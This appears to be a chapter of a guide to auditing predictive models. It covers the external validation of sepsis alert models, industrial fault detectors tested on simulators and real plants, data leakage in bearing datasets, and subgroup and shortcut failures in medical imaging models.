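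The definition of sepsis therefore affects a model's measured accuracy even when nothing else changes. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues tested one set of scores against three definitions. AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the surveillance definition. They also cite a study by Cull and colleagues in which the original Epic model reached 0.83, the top of Epic's advertised range, when sepsis was defined by billing codes.

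The best definition of sepsis onset for an audit depends on what the hospital wants the alert to do. If the alert is meant to bring antibiotics forward, onset should be close to the time when a good doctor would start them. Sepsis-3 may be too late for that. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. With only eight cases, the exact figure may not hold generally, but a model that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could easily be several hours later than the time when clinicians would start treatment.

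### Scores from after doctors suspect sepsis

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The original Epic model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so its score goes up. Two hours later the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, and the high score counts as a successful early warning in the evaluation, even though the doctor already suspected it.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, and used the highest score from each. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. The researchers then calculated the results three times, with different cut-off times for the scores:

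| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Some of the fall would happen to any model, because less information is available early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The extra 0.06 is a rough measure of how much the Epic model relied on clinicians' own suspicions.

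This test may be a little harsh. A doctor can order a lactate test while still quite unsure, and an alert at that point might help, but the cut-off excludes every score from then on. Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had reported benefits to patients. Those benefits matter, but they don't show that the model recognises sepsis before doctors do.

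### How much distribution shift explains

All three of Kamran's AUROCs come from the same model and the same hospitalizations, so distribution shift can't explain the differences between them. Epic's advertised range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the first and the second. The choice of definition and of scores could therefore account for the whole gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan audit, though nobody has shown that it does. People often cite the Epic model as a case of distribution shift, but to find out how much of the gap was due to shift, an auditor would have to apply one definition and one cut-off both at Michigan and at the hospitals that supplied Epic's data.

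Comparisons between hospitals that were all new to the model give better evidence of shift. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the AUROC for each hospital from the study's researchers. It was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and highest, at 0.72, in two hospitals with sepsis rates of 4.0% and 4.8%.

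A higher rate of sepsis does not in itself lower AUROC. The more likely reason is that these hospitals treat sicker patients, whose other illnesses also cause fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests. AUROC varies by 0.18 across the nine hospitals, slightly more than the 0.15 that the Epic model lost when Kamran and colleagues removed scores from after the first order. The effects of patient mix and timing are therefore both large enough to matter. The sepsis rate, the other illnesses and the share of cancer patients probably rise together, so it's hard to tell from only nine hospitals which made the most difference.

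Patel and colleagues combined the published tests of the original sepsis model and got an average AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The 11 results in this average come from only three studies. Nine are from the hospitals in the 2023 study, and the other two are from the Michigan audit and Kamran's study, which cover overlapping periods at the same hospital. Results also varied so much between sites that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. Epic objected in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. That's correct, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

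### The revised Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, is designed to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and can be trained further on data from a hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

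The new version did better than the old one at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The improvement is smaller than a comparison with the 2021 audit's 0.63 would suggest, because the old version also mostly did better on these encounters, which include emergency visits, than it did in that audit.

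Alerts are still a burden, since only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. The score needed to catch that share was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital can't simply copy another's threshold.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis definition during that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

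All four health systems had trained the new version on their own records before using it, so the study in effect tested four local models on later patients from the same systems. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how the model would perform if a hospital installed it unchanged. An auditor should treat each locally trained version as a separate model, with its own validation and its own record of when it was trained.

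The new version's measured performance still depends heavily on how its scores are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 hospitalizations. AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before onset, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. The first method counts sepsis as detected if a single score was high at any time before onset, perhaps days earlier. The second is more informative for a nurse deciding whether to act on a particular score.

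### Sepsis Watch at four emergency departments

A model can also keep its accuracy at a new hospital. Sepsis Watch is a neural network that processes a patient's measurements in sequence. Duke University in North Carolina developed it on records from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of a community health system in Ohio. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.882 and 0.943 in two earlier tests at Duke.

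This shows that a sepsis model can still work far from where it was trained and on data collected more than four years after its training data. Some features of the test made it easier than the Michigan one. The patients came from emergency departments, two of them not attached to a hospital, and the researchers used only the first 36 hours of each encounter. They defined sepsis just as Duke had, whereas the Michigan team changed Epic's definition. They also counted scores up to the hour when the patient met that definition, which requires an order for a blood culture, so some of the scores must come from after a doctor had begun to suspect sepsis. The researchers included people from Duke, so a test by a group without ties to the model would be valuable.

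The study's alert counts need checking too. An earlier version, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports 29 alerts a day for the busiest department in one passage and seven in another, both when one alert in five is correct. If sepsis was as common there as across the whole system, the department had five or six cases a day. Seven alerts would then catch only one or two of them, yet the same passage reports a sensitivity of 76%. The higher count fits the case numbers much better, and a hospital that planned its staffing around the lower one would have too few staff to handle the alerts.

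### Testing rival products on the same patients

The AUROCs of Sepsis Watch (0.92 overall) and the original Epic model (0.63) can't be compared directly, because the two studies differ in patients, sepsis definition and timing, each of which can change AUROC by a tenth or more. To find out whether Sepsis Watch is much better, someone would have to run both models on the same patients. Valan and colleagues did not have access to rival products, and they note that a comparison would have required further contracts and possibly fees.

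The 2026 study compared the old and new Epic versions on the same patients, using the same definition of sepsis, so differences in patients or definition could not explain the gap in accuracy. Both versions came from one company, but a hospital choosing between suppliers would learn far more from a test like this than from each company's own figures. Such a test is easier to arrange for software that reads medical images, since the same image file can go to every supplier unchanged, while each sepsis model needs its own set of inputs from the record system.

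### The silent trial

A test on old records uses data that someone has extracted and usually cleaned. In a silent trial, the model runs on whatever the live record contains at that moment, even if laboratory results are late or codes are missing. The study at Mass General Brigham was a silent trial. From March to August 2024, the revised Epic model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians.

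At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The median warning came 3.4 hours before onset, well after the clinicians in the survey would have started antibiotics.

The scores could not be read as probabilities, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. When rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they differed from the observed risk by an average of 5 percentage points, in a population where 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test, with mixed results. AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate test. They still concluded that performance held up before treatment began.

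Hiding alerts from staff also keeps the alerts from affecting the outcome data. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. A visible alert may prompt both, and the patient is then recorded as a case that the model predicted correctly. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues had this problem because it took place during live use. They could not hide the alerts because the hospitals already depended on them for patient care. They checked that sepsis rates had stayed close to their earlier levels, which is reassuring but can't rule out smaller effects.

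A silent trial should also last long enough to include the conditions staff will face. The one at Mass General Brigham ended in August, before the winter, when flu and other infections fill the wards. No short trial would have prepared a hospital for the surge in sepsis alerts during COVID-19. Valan and colleagues recommend having front-line clinicians review the flagged patients during the trial and choosing the final threshold afterwards. A hospital that does this should check the new threshold on a later set of patients, because it used the first set to choose it. The hospital can learn whether staff respond to the alerts, and whether patients do better as a result, only by turning the alerts on.

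## Testing an industrial model on a real plant

A hospital can test a sepsis model on thousands of past cases, but a plant may have only a handful of recorded faults on which to test a fault detector, because its engineers work hard to prevent them. The engineers can compare a forecast of electricity demand with the demand that follows, or an emissions model with a gas analyser, but they find out whether a fault detector works only when something breaks. Most published evidence for these detectors therefore comes from simulators, where researchers can simulate as many faults as they need.

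### The Tennessee Eastman process

The usual simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, which James Downs and Ernest Vogel published in 1993. It models a chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version of the data, with 53 variables recorded every three minutes, 20 types of fault and 500 runs of each. Researchers have tried nearly every new detection method on the simulator for three decades.

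Chemical companies have plenty of real data but rarely release it because it would reveal their instruments, operating conditions and control strategies, according to Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*. They cite a review which found that researchers had applied only 12% of the reviewed methods to real industrial data.

The simulator can also be too easy. In 2023, Hartung and colleagues tested 27 neural-network methods on it and reported the F1 score of each:

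F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The methods were compared by F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). All of them scored between 0.907 and 0.970, and eight, including an untrained network, had exactly the same score, 0.9333. A detector that flagged every reading would also get 0.9333 if seven in eight readings were faulty, so these eight methods were probably flagging nearly everything.

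### Principal component analysis and autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way to detect faults. Engineers choose a reference period of normal operation and rescale each sensor to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over that period. PCA then finds the directions in which the readings vary most when taken together. The engineers keep the first k directions, which form the columns of a matrix P. For a new set of readings x, the coordinates along these directions are t = Pᵀx, and the reconstruction from those coordinates alone is x̂ = Pt. Two statistics follow:

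T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the reference data along direction i. Hotelling's T² is large when the plant has moved unusually far in a direction in which it normally varies. The squared prediction error (SPE) is large when the sensor readings are no longer related to each other in the usual way. The detector raises an alarm if either statistic exceeds a limit set from the reference data.

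In the turbine described earlier, fuel flow normally follows load. Suppose the two readings have a correlation of 0.95 and the engineers keep one direction, along which both rise together. Then λ₁ is 1.95 and the remaining variance is 0.05. If normal readings follow a bell curve, limits of 10.8 for T² and 0.54 for SPE will each produce a false alarm on 0.1% of normal readings.

| Load (standard deviations from mean) | Fuel flow (standard deviations from mean) | T² | SPE | Alarm |
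|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 4.1 | 0 | None |
| +4 | +4 | 16.4 | 0 | T² |
| −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | SPE |

In the last row, both readings would pass a range check, but SPE catches the odd combination.

An autoencoder is a neural network that does much the same job as PCA. An encoder E compresses the readings into a few numbers, z = E(x), and a decoder D approximately rebuilds the readings from them, x̂ = D(z). Developers train both on normal data to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, and use that error, which is the same quantity as SPE, as the alarm score. An autoencoder restricted to linear operations would learn the same directions as PCA. Without that restriction, it can also follow curved relations, such as fuel flow that climbs faster at high load.

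The extra flexibility makes the result less predictable. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) ran each detector five times with different random starting values. PCA gave the same AUROC to four decimal places every time. On the real plant, the standard deviation of the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.039 on average and 0.125 in the worst case. An auditor who receives a single test result for a neural detector should ask how many training runs it came from.

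Both methods also depend on what the engineers count as normal. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, Islam and Carden (2026) trained one autoencoder on simulated data from three product mixes combined and a separate one on each mix. The shared autoencoder missed the deviation in 77.8% of their stress tests, and the separate ones missed none. However, the tests used recordings of the plant changing from one product to another as a stand-in for attacks. A detector that flags all of these changes would also raise an alarm at every ordinary changeover unless someone paused it. The rolling mill has the same problem when it starts on a new steel.

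### Thirty detectors on a pilot plant

*NoBOOM*, which Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) describe as the first collection of real chemical-process data for this purpose, has made better tests possible. It includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, along with data from laboratory and pilot plants. BASF keeps some details of its process secret, but the data from the smaller plants come with full descriptions of the equipment and each fault.

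University researchers can also cause faults on purpose. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, ran 119 experiments on a small glass distillation column and paired most of the faulty runs with a fault-free one. Methods that had done very well on the Tennessee Eastman data did very badly in the team's preliminary tests on this column.

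In the larger comparison, presented in June 2026, Hartung and colleagues tested 30 methods, 26 of them neural, on a pilot plant in Bavaria that can process five tonnes a year. The plant has two distillation columns and records data from 34 sensors and actuators every 30 seconds. It ran on water alone, a mixture of butanol and water, and a mixture of ethers called OME. Faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator mistakes. Some occurred on their own, and the researchers induced others.

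AUPRC, the second measure in the table, is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

| Data | Anomalous share of test data | Mean F1 | Best F1 | Mean AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.216 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.376 |
| OME | 36% | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.491 |
| Simulator | Not comparable | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.906 |

Averaged over the three mixtures, F1 was 0.532 and AUPRC 0.361, far below the 0.859 and 0.906 on the simulator. Hartung and colleagues give three reasons. Real faults develop gradually, whereas simulated ones usually start with a sudden step. The plant's sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulator's. The plant's automatic controllers also hide faults by compensating for them. If a pipe clogs, for example, a controller may open a valve further to keep the flow steady, so a detector has to monitor the valve as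 well as the flow.

Some of the gap may come from the measures. F1 and AUPRC both depend on how much of the test data is faulty, just as positive predictive value depends on prevalence. In the simulator, faults last for most of a run. With the ordinary F1, a detector that flagged every reading would score 0.40 on the water data, 0.58 on butanol and 0.53 on OME. Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that scores overlapping stretches of time, so their scores are only roughly comparable with these. Even so, the average method on the butanol data may have been no more useful than flagging every reading.

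No method was consistently best. One network that predicts upcoming readings had the best F1 on both water and butanol, but came 28th of 30 on OME and on the simulator. The method that ranked first on the simulator also ranked first on OME, but came 23rd on butanol. Rankings also depended on the measure used. On OME, the method with the highest AUPRC had the second-lowest F1.

It is also unclear whether neural methods are better than classical ones. The paper concludes that they are, but the abstract of its supplement, *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan et al., 2026), reports that simple methods such as PCA often match or beat them. The paper compares the best neural result on each dataset (an average F1 of 0.624) with a single classical method (0.562). The full scores in the supplement show a smaller gap when both sides are treated the same way.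 Comparing single methods narrows it to 0.590 for the best neural method against 0.562, and picking the best method of each kind for each dataset narrows it to 0.624 against 0.572. By AUPRC, the four classical methods did better on average than any group of neural ones. These results give a plant that already runs PCA little reason to replace it.

Hartung and colleagues trained every method from scratch on each mixture, so none of these scores measures how a trained model performs when moved to a new site. Even with this retraining, a method's score on the simulator was a poor guide to its score on a plant. A detector trained on one plant and installed unchanged at another would also face distribution shift.

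### The false-alarm budget

The auditor has to convert the false-positive rate into false alarms per day, because F1 doesn't measure how often the alarm will go off in the control room. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 24 × 60 × 2 = 2,880 decisions a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% gives about 29.

The false-alarm budget is the highest rate that the people responding can handle, and they should agree on it before anyone sees the results. It depends on how many detectors they have to watch. Twenty detectors, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, would produce about 58 false alarms a day. The budget also depends on how rare real faults are. If a plant has one fault a month, three false alarms a day add up to nearly 90 for each real fault.

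Thresholds commonly used in research are much looser than this. Islam and Carden set theirs at the 95th percentile of errors on normal data, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. With a reading every three minutes, that means 24 false alarms a day. A reading every 30 seconds would mean 144.

These figures are averages. Readings taken 30 seconds apart resemble each other, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. A control room that allows for three a day on average may have a quiet week and then get 20 in an hour. Staff might find one burst easier to deal with than 20 separate alarms, or they might switch the detector off.

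### Eleven detectors on a sodium loop

In October 2026, Blakely reported a test with the budget fixed in advance at 0.1%. The test used data from a real plant, a liquid-sodium test loop with 143 data channels, and from a simulator, the Tennessee Eastman process. Blakely trained 11 detectors separately on normal data from each. Four were classical, including PCA and T², two were neural, and the other five learned which sensors depend on each other.

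Blakely then added artificial disturbances to recordings of normal operation, to imitate tampering with sensors or controls. The faults in Hartung's simulator differed from those in the pilot plant, but Blakely used the same procedure on both processes and scaled each change to the sensor's range. Seven disturbances could be applied to both. For four of these at moderate severity, the table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

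| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Flow oscillation | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

On the real plant, the best neural result on sensor drift fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Classical detectors kept 1.00 on five of the seven disturbances, but fell from 1.00 to 0.06 on flow oscillation. An engineer could not have predicted that drop from the classical detectors' simulator scores, which were 1.00 for all six disturbances they could detect.

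A score of 0.10 may be less bad than it looks, because it counts readings, not events. An hour of drift contains 120 readings, and flagging 12 of them is enough to detect the drift. The timing of the first flag then matters, but the score does not reflect it. If all 12 flags come in the last few minutes, the warning may be too late.

The detectors' ranking carried over from simulator to plant somewhat better than their scores did. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs changed order. The agreement between the two rankings is weak evidence, since it was no longer statistically significant when Blakely used only the moderate disturbances. An engineer could reasonably use simulator results to choose which detectors to try, but not to predict how many faults they will catch.

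A plant may also need more than one detector. One classical detector, which tracks how fast readings change, ranked a sensor stuck at a wrong value as less anomalous than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always has some noise. PCA detected the stuck sensor almost perfectly.

We can't tell from this experiment how much of the fall is due to simulation, because the two processes differ in other ways. The simulated process is a chemical plant with 53 channels, and the real one is a sodium loop with 143. Several detectors average the 30 most unusual channels, which is more than half of the channels in the simulator but only about a fifth of those in the real plant. To isolate the effect of simulation, someone would have to put the same faults into a real plant and a simulator of that plant.

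The sodium loop was also running steadily in 96.4% of the 2,796 segments of its record, and no segment covered a startup or shutdown. Blakely expects neural detectors to overtake classical ones in a plant that often changes state, because PCA assumes one fixed pattern of normal operation. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on this loop.

The test periods lay inside the training period, so the detectors had already been trained on the normal data from those hours. Blakely also set the alarm thresholds on training data. On a new month of data, the same thresholds could produce more than three false alarms a day. Blakely created the disturbances by editing recordings, so no controller responded to them, whereas controllers did respond in the pilot plant.

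### The same bearing in training and test data

Overlap between training and test data is a far more serious problem in research on bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly. A worn bearing vibrates differently from one in good condition, and several universities have published recordings of these vibrations from test benches. Each bench has only a few bearings, but researchers record each one at several loads or speeds and cut the recordings into many short pieces.

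If they divide those pieces at random, pieces from the same bearing end up in both the training and the test data. Dividing by load doesn't prevent this, because each bearing ran at every load. Every bearing has its own vibration pattern, apart from any fault, so a model can learn to recognise bearing 7 and label it faulty because it was faulty in the training data. This is a form of data leakage, in which a flaw in the test lets a model use information it won't have in practice.

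*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis* (Vieira, Bauler et al., 2025) measured the effect by training a neural network once and changing only the test data. Earlier studies had changed the training data too, so a worse result could have come from training on fewer bearings. The table gives AUROC on two public datasets, one from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and one from Paderborn University in Germany.

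| Test data | Case Western | Paderborn |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings not used in training | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Training bearings under other conditions | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 1.00 | 0.99 |

On new Paderborn bearings, the network did barely better than chance, though a careless test would have given it an almost perfect score. The gap in the Case Western results probably slightly overstates the effect of changing bearings, because the new bearings there also had damage of a different size.

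Leakage can also make people choose the wrong model. In a simulation by Vieira and colleagues, the best accuracy any detector could achieve on new bearings was 90.3%. One type of model beat that limit when tested on its training bearings, which is possible only by memorizing them. It looked better than a simpler model, but the simpler one did better on new bearings once there were at least four to train on. On the Case Western data, a classical method did better than the best neural network under a careful split, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.75.

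The careless split is still normal practice. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues checked, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one gave no details. All 18 reported results above 94%.

An auditor should ask which physical parts were recorded in the training and test sets, as well as how many recordings each set contains. The test set should contain parts or machines the model has not seen, depending on which will be new when it is used. A plant that replaces bearings during maintenance needs a test on unseen bearings. If a supplier sells the same detector to many plants, it needs a test on unseen machines. Hospitals have the same problem with returning patients, and should keep all of a patient's stays in the same set.

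### Records from operating plants

Few public records describe fault detectors failing in operating plants. The tests above used a simulator, a pilot plant, a sodium test loop and laboratory benches, and none followed a detector that staff at a production plant were relying on. Islam and Carden mention a 2014 cyberattack that damaged a German steel mill and malware that reached a petrochemical plant's safety system in 2017, but they cite these as reasons for better monitoring, not as failures of machine-learning detectors. There is no industrial counterpart to the Michigan audit of the Epic model. The lack of records doesn't mean that the detectors work, since companies that keep their process data secret have even less reason to publish their failures.

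Pilot plants can't fill the whole gap either, because, as Hartung and colleagues point out, severe equipment failures and faults that spread through a plant are too dangerous to cause on purpose. Operators most want to catch these failures.

An operator can still run a detector silently, as hospitals do, and compare its flags with maintenance records. A trial that includes a startup, a shutdown and a change of product will give a good estimate of the false alarm rate. Its estimate of the missed fault rate will be much less precise, because few faults will occur during the trial. If there are five faults and the detector catches them all, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 55% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

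## Finding the groups and shortcuts that a good average hides

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of the condition also show a drain. A model trained on these images can score well by detecting drains, which are much easier to see than a thin layer of air. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the results of one model that did this. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, so the model did worst on the patients for whom it could have been most useful.

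The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the development data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere. The bearing detectors that recognised individual bearings also relied on a shortcut. The patients without drains are a hidden subgroup, an unlabelled group in the data with a much higher error rate than average. A group can also stay hidden just because it is small. If it makes up 2% of cases and the model gets half of them wrong, it adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate.

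### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues adapted a general framework for auditing AI into a procedure for finding such failures. The auditor first writes down what the model is for and how it should improve care. The auditor then maps the task, recording what happens to the data before the model receives them, who sees the output, what they do next, and which existing checks would catch a mistake.

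The auditor then lists possible failures, using an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. Each failure gets a score for how much harm it would do, how often it is likely to happen and how easily staff would notice it in time, and these are combined into a risk priority number. The scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it. The number only helps the auditor decide what to test first.

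Auditors use three kinds of test. In subgroup tests, the auditor compares results by age, sex and other recorded characteristics, and by features of the task, such as the type of fracture or the scanner. Someone often has to label the task features by hand. In error analysis, the auditor looks for anything the model's individual errors have in common. In targeted tests, the auditor changes one thing in the input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues also count a right answer reached through a shortcut as an error, because the model is likely to fail later.

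A hospital can do most of this without the vendor's code, and usually without the training data, as long as it can submit new cases and see the outputs.

Finally, the auditor records what people will do about each problem. A developer can retrain the model, move the threshold or narrow the intended use. A hospital can add a human check, stop using the model for some patients, or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on a minimum performance below which the hospital switches the model off. They also point out that excluding a group from a useful model may leave that group with worse care than everyone else.

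### The hip-fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, audited a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. Some of them had built the model, so the audit was not independent. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, and they tested it on 400 images of other patients there, half with a fracture.

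The model's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the radiologists, because the researchers counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a failure to find the fracture. When they counted such answers as positive, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985.

The model got ten of the 400 images wrong, missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. The subgroup tests planned in advance found nothing alarming. The model's AUROC was lowest among patients over 80, at 0.988, but higher than the radiologists' 0.967 for the same patients. The only type of fracture on which the radiologists beat the model was subtle fractures, and there were just nine of those. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't test for differences there.

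The most important finding came from a radiologist who looked at all ten errors and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones. The team went back through the 400 images and found six such hips, with either Paget's disease (which makes bone thick and misshapen) or a badly deformed head of the thigh bone. The model got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. No breakdown by age or sex would have revealed this group, because there was no label for abnormal bones until someone looked at the errors.

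With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% error rate runs from 12% to 88%. The radiologist also defined the group after seeing the errors, which makes a coincidence more likely. If ten errors fell at random among 400 images, the chance that three or more would land in a particular group of six is about 1 in 4,600. Even if the radiologist might have noticed any of 100 such groups, the chance of a coincidence would be only about 2%. The model therefore probably has trouble with abnormal bones, although its true error rate on them could be well below 50%.

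One of the missed fractures was badly displaced and would have been easy for a doctor to see. The researchers used a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In general, the model seemed to rely on the inner edge of the bone and neglect the outer edge. It may have missed this fracture because the broken pieces lined up into a smooth inner curve, like that of a healthy hip. This explanation is only a guess from a single error, and saliency maps are known to be unreliable.

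The audit also included an external validation on 81 images from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures. AUROC was 0.980, almost as good as in Adelaide. But at the original threshold of 0.62, sensitivity dropped from 95.5% to 75%, and the model missed ten of the 40 fractures. It still ranked the images well but gave many fractures much lower scores than before, which a hospital checking only AUROC would not have noticed. To catch 39 of the 40 fractures, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which produced false alarms on five of the 41 hips without a fracture. They chose this threshold using the same 81 images, so it would need a further test.

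In response, the researchers said each new hospital would have to set its own threshold. The audit's recommendations also included monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed hips and excluding these patients if the problem is confirmed. The software already recognises and excludes hips with metal implants, but someone would have to identify deformed hips before the model could exclude them.

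### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on new patients. The table gives their AUROCs.

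| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals' data looks excellent on the pooled test data, with an AUROC of 0.931. But on each hospital separately, it did about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone. The pooled AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three-quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUROC of 0.861.

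Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right helped the network, but covering them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

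To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the high pooled score, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
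| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unevenly the cases were split between the two training hospitals, the better the model did on those hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. This held whichever hospital had more of the cases, although the Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Pooling data may still help, since in the original data the model trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUROC in Indiana. But its internal score made it look much better than it was.

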